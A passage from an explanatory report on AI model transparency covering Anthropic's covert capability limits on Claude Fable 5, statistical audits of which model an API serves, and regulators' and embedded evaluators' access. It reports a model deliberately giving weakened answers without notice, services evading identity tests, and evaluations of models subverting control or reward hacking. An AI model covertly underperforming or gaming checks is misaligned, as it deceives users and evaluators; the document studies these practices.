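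Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the model in his own work building models, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complaining that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

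The secrecy also caused practical problems. Users had helped to improve earlier classifiers by reporting harmless requests that Anthropic had blocked, but they could not report a weakened answer they didn't recognise. Anthropic could also have widened the limits later without outsiders knowing for sure. AI safety researchers often train and modify language models themselves, and *Silent safeguards* found that hardly any of them could tell whether their work would trigger the limits.

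The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued that Fable 5's hidden limits would worry many more people than they affected. Anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning might suspect sabotage, so openly switching users to Opus 4.8 would do less harm, even if it happened ten times as often. The same post objected that every AI company invisibly suppresses some kinds of answer. Training a model to avoid violent content does change its answers without notice, but that kind of restriction applies whoever is asking, and testers can look for it. Fable 5's hidden limits applied only when a detector flagged a request, which makes them much harder to find and measure.

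### The effect on outside tests

Even the visible fallbacks made Fable 5 difficult to evaluate. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its index of ten tests on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, and the published score combined both models' answers, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Another testing company, Vals AI, published two scores for Fable 5 on the science test GPQA Diamond, using different rules for refusals. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the score was 93%, which put Fable 5 in second place. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score was 56% and Fable 5 came 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 38 of the 93 percentage points. On the company's overall index, which contains fewer flagged questions, the choice of rule changed the score by only 0.2 points.

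Testers could find out which model had answered, though in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, they had to search the logs because the notice was separate from the answer. The hidden limits would have left no such record. A tester who used Fable 5 on tasks in training language models would have mistaken deliberately weakened answers for the model's best work and published a score that was too low. The same error could make a model seem less able to speed up AI research, which is one of the dangers safety evaluators test for. Only Anthropic's selected partners, who had access to Mythos 5, might have avoided the problem.

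### The reversal and the present rules

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, while warning that visible safeguards might cause more false positives. One user who commented on the *Silent safeguards* post had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The user thought the work was good and would not have realised a switch had happened without the notice.

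On June 11, Anthropic revised the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. Readers can learn from the revised card that the safeguards changed, but it no longer contains the original estimate of 0.03%.

Fable 5 has changed several more times since then.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Visible fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation; hidden limits for frontier model development |
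| June 11 | Revised card describes visible fallbacks for frontier model development too |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after new US export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier |
| August 6 | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier |

Anthropic added the July classifier because Amazon researchers had found a way around the earlier safeguards. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who had selected "Fable 5" in the menu could therefore have got Opus 4.8 more often in July than in June.

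The August update had the opposite effect. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still cause fallbacks, so Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research.

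The 85% reduction is the company's own figure, and the company doesn't give the starting rate. The same reduction could take the fallback rate for biology questions from 80% to 12%, or from 20% to 3%. A doctor deciding whether to use Fable 5 would need to know the actual rate.

Under the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, flagged requests about biology and frontier model development go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning rather than rerouting them. Its apps show a notice at each switch and a label with the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

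API customers get no fallback unless they set one up. When a request is blocked, Anthropic's servers return a reason for stopping along with status code 200, which normally means the request succeeded. A developer whose program checks only for error codes could mistake the blocked request for an ordinary reply. Customers who set up a fallback pay for the Opus answer separately at Opus's price, so the bill provides another record of which model answered.

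### Faults that nobody intended

The hidden limits and the router were deliberate. Companies also change their models' answers by accident, and then even their own staff may not know what users are getting. In September 2025, after weeks of complaints about Claude's quality, Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults in its servers, none of which involved a change to the models' training.

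One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Once a message went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted.

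The other two faults were in the arithmetic. A misconfiguration on some of Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a question in English might get an answer containing Thai or Chinese characters. The third fault was an error in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a chip. The error involved a mismatch between numbers stored at different levels of precision, and it could exclude the most probable token when the service picked the next one.

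Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. The company also said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. This denial may be true, but it is weaker evidence than the admission because it benefits Anthropic and outsiders couldn't have confirmed it.

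In early 2026, developers complained again, this time about Claude Code. Goldman describes a wave of complaints about changes that Anthropic had made quietly. In April, Anthropic traced the problems to three changes in the product:

- In March, it had lowered the default effort setting from high to medium to reduce waiting times. It restored the old default about a month later.
- Another change in March was supposed to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, the software went on discarding reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
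- In April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter. This reduced the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it within days.

Two of these changes were intentional, although the harm was not. The changes made the product worse without altering the underlying model. According to Anthropic, none of them affected the API, so an outsider who reran a benchmark through it would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that the developers were imagining the problem.

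### What companies still don't publish

Both companies now tell users more about model switching than they did when GPT-5 came out, but four kinds of information normally remain private. Secrecy is easiest to justify for the thresholds of safety classifiers. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one it catches. If the company raises the threshold so that the classifier catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1%, the figure falls to about 11. Both users and attackers would like to know which threshold the company has chosen. Anthropic illustrates its choice with diagrams of a "safety margin" that contain no numbers.

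Routing shares by topic would be less useful to an attacker. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but a cybersecurity specialist can learn little from an average across all users. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown by topic for its router either. Competitors might learn something about a company's customers from such a breakdown, though rounded percentages for a few broad subjects would probably reveal very little.

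Companies are also reluctant to disclose precision in a useful form. About half of those in the 2025 Transparency Index stated it, but a single statement doesn't show whether every server uses the same precision or whether the company changed it later.

The dates of unannounced changes may be the most useful facts that companies don't publish for outside testers. At present, someone who finds that a model has become worse at coding can only run more tests and look for a statistical difference, without knowing whether the model, the system prompt or the server caused it. Publishing a date would reveal almost nothing to a competitor. Anthropic included dates in both of its accounts of faults, but by then its users had spent weeks trying to work out what had changed.

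## Testing from outside which model is answering

Outsiders who want to know which model is answering can only send requests and read the answers. Asking the model for its name proves little, because whoever runs the service can put any name in the system prompt. Nor does a single answer prove much, since a model may answer the same question differently each time and two models may give the same answer. Testers therefore collect many answers and compare them statistically with answers from a trusted copy of the model, called the reference.

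Researchers built these tests mainly to check intermediaries. Some host open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, while gateways and resellers pass requests on to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An intermediary can profit by charging for an expensive model and secretly serving a cheaper one.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. It has four steps:

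1. The tester chooses some prompts. In the main experiments, these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the service, using the same settings for both.
3. The tester takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, counts the positions at which their text matches, and calculates a distance between the two samples.
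4. The tester checks whether chance alone could explain a distance that large.

The distance in step 3 is:

distance = similarity within the reference sample + similarity within the service's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

Suppose two answers match at 12 positions on average, whichever samples they come from. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If mixed pairs match at only 9 positions, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For step 4, the tester repeatedly draws two samples from the reference alone and calculates the distance between them. If the service's distance is larger than 95% of these distances, the tester flags the service, which limits false alarms to about 5%.

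A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had altered by quantization or watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. The test always detected a completely different model, except within the Llama family. A host could save a lot of money by substituting Llama 3.1 8B for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, but the test's power against that swap was only 75%.

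In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 Llama services from nine companies. To avoid penalising a common form of rounding, they flagged a service only if it differed from Meta's model at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, but the code is public and each audit cost less than a dollar, so a sceptic could repeat the work.

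### Ranking answers with a local copy

A dishonest host might notice the same prompts arriving ten times each and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoided this by sending 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations, once each. They also generated 100 answers to each prompt with a copy of the model they ran themselves.

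The tester scores all the answers with the local copy, which ranks every possible token by probability at each position, giving the most probable token rank 1. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a very predictable answer scores near zero. The tester then calculates the fraction of the 100 local answers that score lower than the service's answer.

If the service runs the same model, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten fractions should fall in each tenth of the range. If 25 fall in the top tenth, the service is choosing improbable words too often. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the fractions are from an even spread. The tester flags the service if a departure that large would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

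Zhu and colleagues simulated a host that diverts only some requests by mixing answers from a genuine model and an altered one, then averaged the test's power over every proportion from 0 to 100%. For Gemma 2 9B stored at 4 bits, the average was 39%, compared with 21% for the two-sample test. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, neither test exceeded 9%, barely above the false alarm rate. A change this hard to detect may matter little to most users.

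Both tests show only whether a service's answers fit the reference's overall distribution. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks based on the random seed the service used to pick its tokens. A tester with the seed and the parameters could check individual answers, but the host would have to cooperate. The rank-based test works without the host's cooperation but requires a local copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT-6.

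### Random numbers and arbitrary choices

Two methods from 2026 work on closed models because they need only the text of the answers. Both rely on language models being bad at making random choices. For example, when asked to choose a random digit, one model might pick 7 far too often, while another might favor 4.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method in which a tester asks a service for random numbers or short random strings. The tester first collects such answers from the official service and from models that might replace the advertised one, and trains a classifier on them to recognise answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. The tester then uses a small pilot to calculate how many requests the audit will need, and fixes that number before contacting the suspect service.

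The proportion of unusual answers also gives an estimate of the share of requests that the service diverts:

diverted share = (f − a) ÷ (q − a)

Here f is the proportion of unusual answers from the suspect service, a is the proportion from the genuine model and q is the proportion from the substitute. If f is 19.4%, a is 2% and q is 60%, the estimated share of answers coming from the substitute is (19.4 − 2) ÷ (60 − 2), or 30%. If the tester doesn't know which model the substitute is, and so doesn't know q, setting q to 100% gives a minimum estimate, which is about 18% in this example.

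Zhang, Zhang and Qin used real answers from 17 models to simulate dishonest gateways. With 80 requests per audit and 30% of them diverted to another model, IRIS detected the diversion 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits of honest services. Its estimate of the diverted share was typically within about four percentage points of the true share. But the 85% covers only the 218 pairs of models that were reasonably easy to tell apart. The other 54 pairs included closely related models, which are plausible substitutes for each other.

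*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA), which uses five prompts that each ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester sends each prompt 1,000 times to the official service to build a reference, and 50 times to the suspect service, for a total of 250 requests per audit. A chi-squared test compares the two services' choices on each prompt. The tester then combines the five results with a formula that gives most weight to the strongest evidence, so a clear difference on one prompt can be enough to flag a mismatch even if the other four show nothing.

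Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, DFA was correct more than 99.5% of the time, at $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. DFA estimates the diverted share by finding the mixture of two models that best explains the choices. If the advertised model picks blue 60% of the time, the substitute 20% and the suspect service 48%, the best explanation is that the service diverts 30% of requests. With half the requests diverted, the typical error was about six percentage points after 250 requests and three after 1,000. These estimates come from simulations that used stored answers and a constant rate of diversion, so a real service would probably be harder to measure.

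| Test | What the tester sends | Requests to the suspect service | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Text to continue | About 250 | Answers from a trusted copy |
| Rank-based test | Ordinary prompts | 100 | A local copy of the model |
| IRIS | Requests for random numbers or strings | 80 in the main gateway test | Answers from the official service and possible substitutes |
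| DFA | Arbitrary choices | 250 | Answers from the official service; also from possible substitutes to estimate the share |

Like AI companies, the inventors of these tests tend to report better results for their own work than their rivals get. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, found that IRIS wrongly flagged 4 of 16 honest services, a far higher rate than the 1.7% its inventors reported. Their own method, KBF, records a model's answers to questions about obscure numerical facts, including its characteristic wrong answers. They also ran five models with various system prompts, temperatures and added documents, as an honest reseller might. In 30 trials without any substitution, KBF raised no false alarms, IRIS raised 6 and the two-sample test raised 29. The two-sample test correctly detected that the answers had changed, but a tester would be wrong to conclude from this that the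 model had changed.

### How many questions a tester needs

A simpler approach is to run a benchmark and see whether the score has fallen, but this works badly when a service diverts only a few requests to another model. Suppose 95% of requests go to a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and 5% go to one that answers 60%. The average score falls only to 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 60, or 79%.

The number of questions needed to detect a drop of size d from a known baseline p is roughly:

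n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.01, the tester needs about 12,500 questions, or 63 times as many as GPQA Diamond contains. A tester who also had to estimate the baseline from a separate sample would need about 25,000 questions for each service.

Suppose the service diverts every question about virology and nothing else. A tester who knows this can ask only about virology, where the score falls from 80% to 60%. That drop is 20 times as large as on a general benchmark, so the tester needs only one four-hundredth as many questions, or about 31 (36 by a more exact formula). A tester who doesn't know the topic can check 20 topics separately, with a stricter threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. This takes about 60 questions per topic, or 1,200 in total, which is still far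 fewer than a general benchmark requires.

Benchmark scores can fail to reveal even a complete substitution. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited a reseller's "GPT-4o mini" that appeared to be the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The two models' scores differ by only 1.7 percentage points on GPQA (44.6% and 42.9%), but by 11 points on the harder AIME 2025.

Identity tests need fewer requests because two models can have equal scores and still write noticeably different answers. When the two models were easy to tell apart, IRIS typically needed about 64 requests to rank a service that diverted 5% of requests as more suspicious than an honest service in 95% of comparisons. For similar models, halving the diverted share roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. Fang and colleagues could detect diversion 95% of the time only once a service sent between 15% and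 34% of requests to a cheap model, or between 22% and 55% to a model in the same class as the advertised one.

These figures assume that the service diverts requests at random. Anthropic's safety classifiers and OpenAI's router routed requests by content, and a virology classifier is unlikely to divert a request for a random digit. A tester could run IRIS or DFA thousands of times on such a service without detecting any diversion. The two-sample test suits this kind of routing better because it can use prompts on any topic, but the tester needs a reference that answers those prompts without diversion.

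### Audits of gateways and resellers

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, nine of which offered GPT-5. They trained classifiers on official services' answers to 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events. The classifier recognised 97% of the official GPT-5's answers. It recognised between 89% and 97% of the answers at five of the gateways offering GPT-5, but only 13%, 35%, 48% and 71% at the other four.

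A rate of 13% makes it very unlikely that the gateway was passing requests to GPT-5 unchanged. It doesn't necessarily mean that the gateway diverted the other 87%, because a hidden system prompt could also make genuine answers look unfamiliar. A gateway can also overcharge customers without switching models. The classifier recognised 90% of the GPT-4o answers from one gateway, which charged 63% more than its own published prices implied. Lin and colleagues concealed the gateways' names, so customers can't use the results to avoid the bad ones.

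Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied resellers that offer closed models in countries where the official companies don't, and that don't say how they get access. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, so some published findings about a named model may describe a different one. They then tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers with LLMmap, an older tool that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Eleven offerings failed the test. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

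How much these failures prove depends on LLMmap's error rate. In a trial with six services whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false alarm rate, 24 honest offerings would produce fewer than one failure on average. But Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest services, a rate that would produce seven or eight failures. If LLMmap catches 95% of substitutions, a substituted model is about 32 times as likely to fail the test as an honest one at the lower false alarm rate, but only about 3 times as likely at the higher one.

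A reseller's service can pass the test and still perform much worse than the developer's own. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's own service. A faulty setting or a shared supplier might explain why all three did equally badly, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause.

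In their own audit, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, and none as GPT-5.4. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a high price. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. If the failures were only noise, they should not have depended so much on price. The pattern suggests that the cheaper versions often differed from the official model in some way, though the platforms had not necessarily replaced it with another model.

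### Services that have no independent reference

All these gateway audits treat the official service as genuine. That is reasonable when the suspect is a reseller, but it makes the audits useless when the suspect is OpenAI or Anthropic, because nobody outside those companies has another copy of GPT-6 or Claude to compare against. An outsider can compare a company's service with its own earlier answers, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This might reveal that something changed on a particular day, but if the company had diverted requests since launch, the answers would show no change.

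The answers may also depend on who is asking. Fang and colleagues note that an intermediary can route requests by account, time or server load. Official services do some of this openly. In ChatGPT, for example, a user's plan helps determine which model answers. An auditor with one new account may therefore get a different model from a long-standing customer. Having many volunteers run the same test from their own accounts would show more of this variation, but it would cost more, and they would all need to use the same settings.

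A dishonest service could also learn to recognise the tests. Few real customers ask for a random number 80 times in a row, so a service could send such requests to the genuine model and the rest to another. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work showing that fine-tuning can make a weaker model imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Fresh questions that resemble ordinary use are a partial defence.

### What a difference can mean

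Honest services can also produce different outputs from the same model. Zhu and colleagues ran one Llama model on two kinds of Nvidia chip, and the two-sample test detected a difference in 14% of trials, well above the intended 5%. It also flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same open-weight model, which its inventors attribute to differences in quantization and low-level software. When Miao and colleagues gave DeepSeek Flash minor instructions, such as to use lower case or answer directly, DFA rejected the genuine model in at least 99% of audits.

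A tester who finds a difference can't tell its cause from the answers alone. Telling whether the host cheated or made a mistake is even harder. The model's developer can investigate better because it knows how the model should behave.

Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, built a test for other companies that host the model. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that users often choose a host for speed or price and may overlook differences in accuracy. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test replays a fixed set of conversations in which the model may use tools. It then compares the host's results with Moonshot's on when the model calls a tool and whether the call has the right format.

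In the results for November 15, 2025, Moonshot's official service made 1,958 tool calls with the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking, all correctly formatted. The version hosted by Fireworks also made no formatting errors, but it made only 1,703 calls, 13% fewer. A test of formatting alone would have missed this difference. Moonshot competes for customers with hosts such as Fireworks, so it has some incentive to find fault with them. But the verifier is open-source, so a host that disputes its score can run the test itself.

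A host can run the right model and still score poorly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's tool-calling results with vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models. It recommends using copies of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. A host with an old template could have failed the verifier even with the right parameters. An engineer could trace this problem because the model, the template and the serving software were public. Someone who finds a similar difference in a closed service has to ask the company what caused it.

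## Who is allowed to see the withheld details

A few outsiders can see information that AI companies keep from the public. European regulators can demand documents about training, and in the second half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams of evaluators examine internal records. These groups are allowed to see much more than they can publish, and none of them appears to have published a reward weight or the share of requests that each model answers.

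### What European regulators can ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 and Claude, to keep technical documentation. *Annex XI* (2024) lists what this documentation must contain, including the "key design choices" in training and "what the model is designed to optimise for". None of the American state laws described below comes as close to requiring information about rewards.

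The phrase plausibly covers reward weights. In the earlier example of answers A and B, halving the weight on correctness made training favour the wrong answer, so a description without the weights would omit something essential. But a company could argue that "correctness and human preference" is an adequate description, and the law gives it some room to do so. *Annex XI* requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and its clause on optimisation doesn't require numbers.

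The Code of Practice from the European Commission (2025) is a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it commit to keeping their documentation up to date, and it includes a form for doing so. The form splits the clause into two fields, one for a general description of the main training stages, including what the model is designed to optimise for, and one for how and why the company made its main design choices. The form's sample answer mentions next-word prediction followed by post-training on human preferences. A company could answer in similar detail without mentioning any reward weights.

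The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, gets the description of training only "upon request", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Businesses that build products on a model get a separate set of facts. Prighter's *Annex XII*, a copy of the relevant list, starts with the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and interaction with outside hardware and software. The list doesn't repeat the clause on optimisation. The public gets a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). OpenAI's ticked box for hours of audio comes from one of these summaries.

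Routing gets less attention than training. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also describe how a system's software components feed into one another, where applicable. This description could cover a router, or a classifier that sends requests to an older model. It would explain the design, but the AI Office would still have to ask how often each model answers.

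Some open-weight developers may not have to prepare the documentation. The Act exempts models with a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Using the common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Whether the presumption applies to V4-Pro may therefore depend on how much computing DeepSeek used in post-training.

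These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, enforcement is four months old and hasn't started for many older models.

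A company can't lawfully refuse a valid request from the AI Office, but the Office must protect any trade secrets it receives. An official could therefore see all the reward weights used to train a model but be unable to publish them.

### American state laws

The main US state laws deal with training data and catastrophic risk. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newest laws.

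| Law | In force from | Main requirements | Rewards or routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | January 2026 | A public summary of training datasets, including those for fine-tuning | Not mentioned, though a dataset of human preferences may count |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Relevant only if they affect catastrophic risk |
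| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Relevant only if they affect catastrophic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Depends on what the auditor examines |

A company could comply with all four laws without disclosing a reward weight or a routing share. SB 53 may still make some self-reports more believable, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The deterrent is modest because the maximum fine is $1 million and the strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

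SB 53 also lets a company remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Readers at least learn that something is missing, and an investigator could later compare the two versions.

Illinois's audits could cover more of the training process, depending on what companies promise in their safety frameworks. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its framework has no reason to look at rewards if the framework doesn't mention them. But if Anthropic's framework included the company's target of letting graders see private reasoning in less than 0.1% of training episodes, an auditor could check that figure against the training logs.

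### METR at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has had unusually deep access to Anthropic. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work on company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

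Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Reward weights are training information, so METR's staff might be able to see them, but Anthropic would probably remove them from any report.

METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports with less access. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a February 2026 report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

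METR's largest study of Anthropic so far examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It ran from August 12 to October 29, starting two months before the announcement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

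Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders would have struggled to make this finding about training because Anthropic publishes so little about its computing power. But the study was about the pace of research, so readers can't learn from it what Anthropic rewarded or which model its customers get.

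Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the withheld information. Brinsa notes that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

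The most useful result for readers of company reports came from comparing the public and private versions of one. Anthropic let METR read the private version of its August Risk Report for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa quotes the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

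Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the sentence sounded more certain than Anthropic was. METR agreed that the models available in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to that threshold. A reviewer with access to the withheld details could make the same kind of comparison for a system card's account of post-training, which may also use a vague sentence in place of a number.

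### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced four narrower agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from the evaluators' announcements and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's terms at length.

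| Evaluator | Subject | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether training encourages it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions | Two reports, one of them on training incentives |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, monitoring records | Its findings, after redaction |
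| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and reward hacking | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Models' internal activity | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assessment comes closest to reward design, because one of the claims it will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. That claim would be hard to judge without knowing what OpenAI rewarded. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. It also cites an earlier published finding, made jointly with OpenAI, that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses, but it gives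 no reward weights.

METR will have access to many of the records an outsider would need to study a training run. It can set its own priorities and run its own searches within the limits it agrees with OpenAI. It could use the records to find faults that OpenAI's tests missed, such as another grader that saw private reasoning.

None of the four agreements is about production routing. OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", so no one has been explicitly assigned to check which model answers ChatGPT's users. This gap is surprising because a few days of routing records would settle questions that outside testers can't answer with thousands of requests.

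OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion. Apollo's terms prohibit redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, and allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But a company that wants to hide an embarrassing reward weight can truthfully call it confidential, so this protection works best for findings that don't depend on trade secrets.

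Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which would be informative, although readers might not learn what the employee said.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of one evaluator's access. Transluce's staff will have access for six weeks from early December, though Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs.

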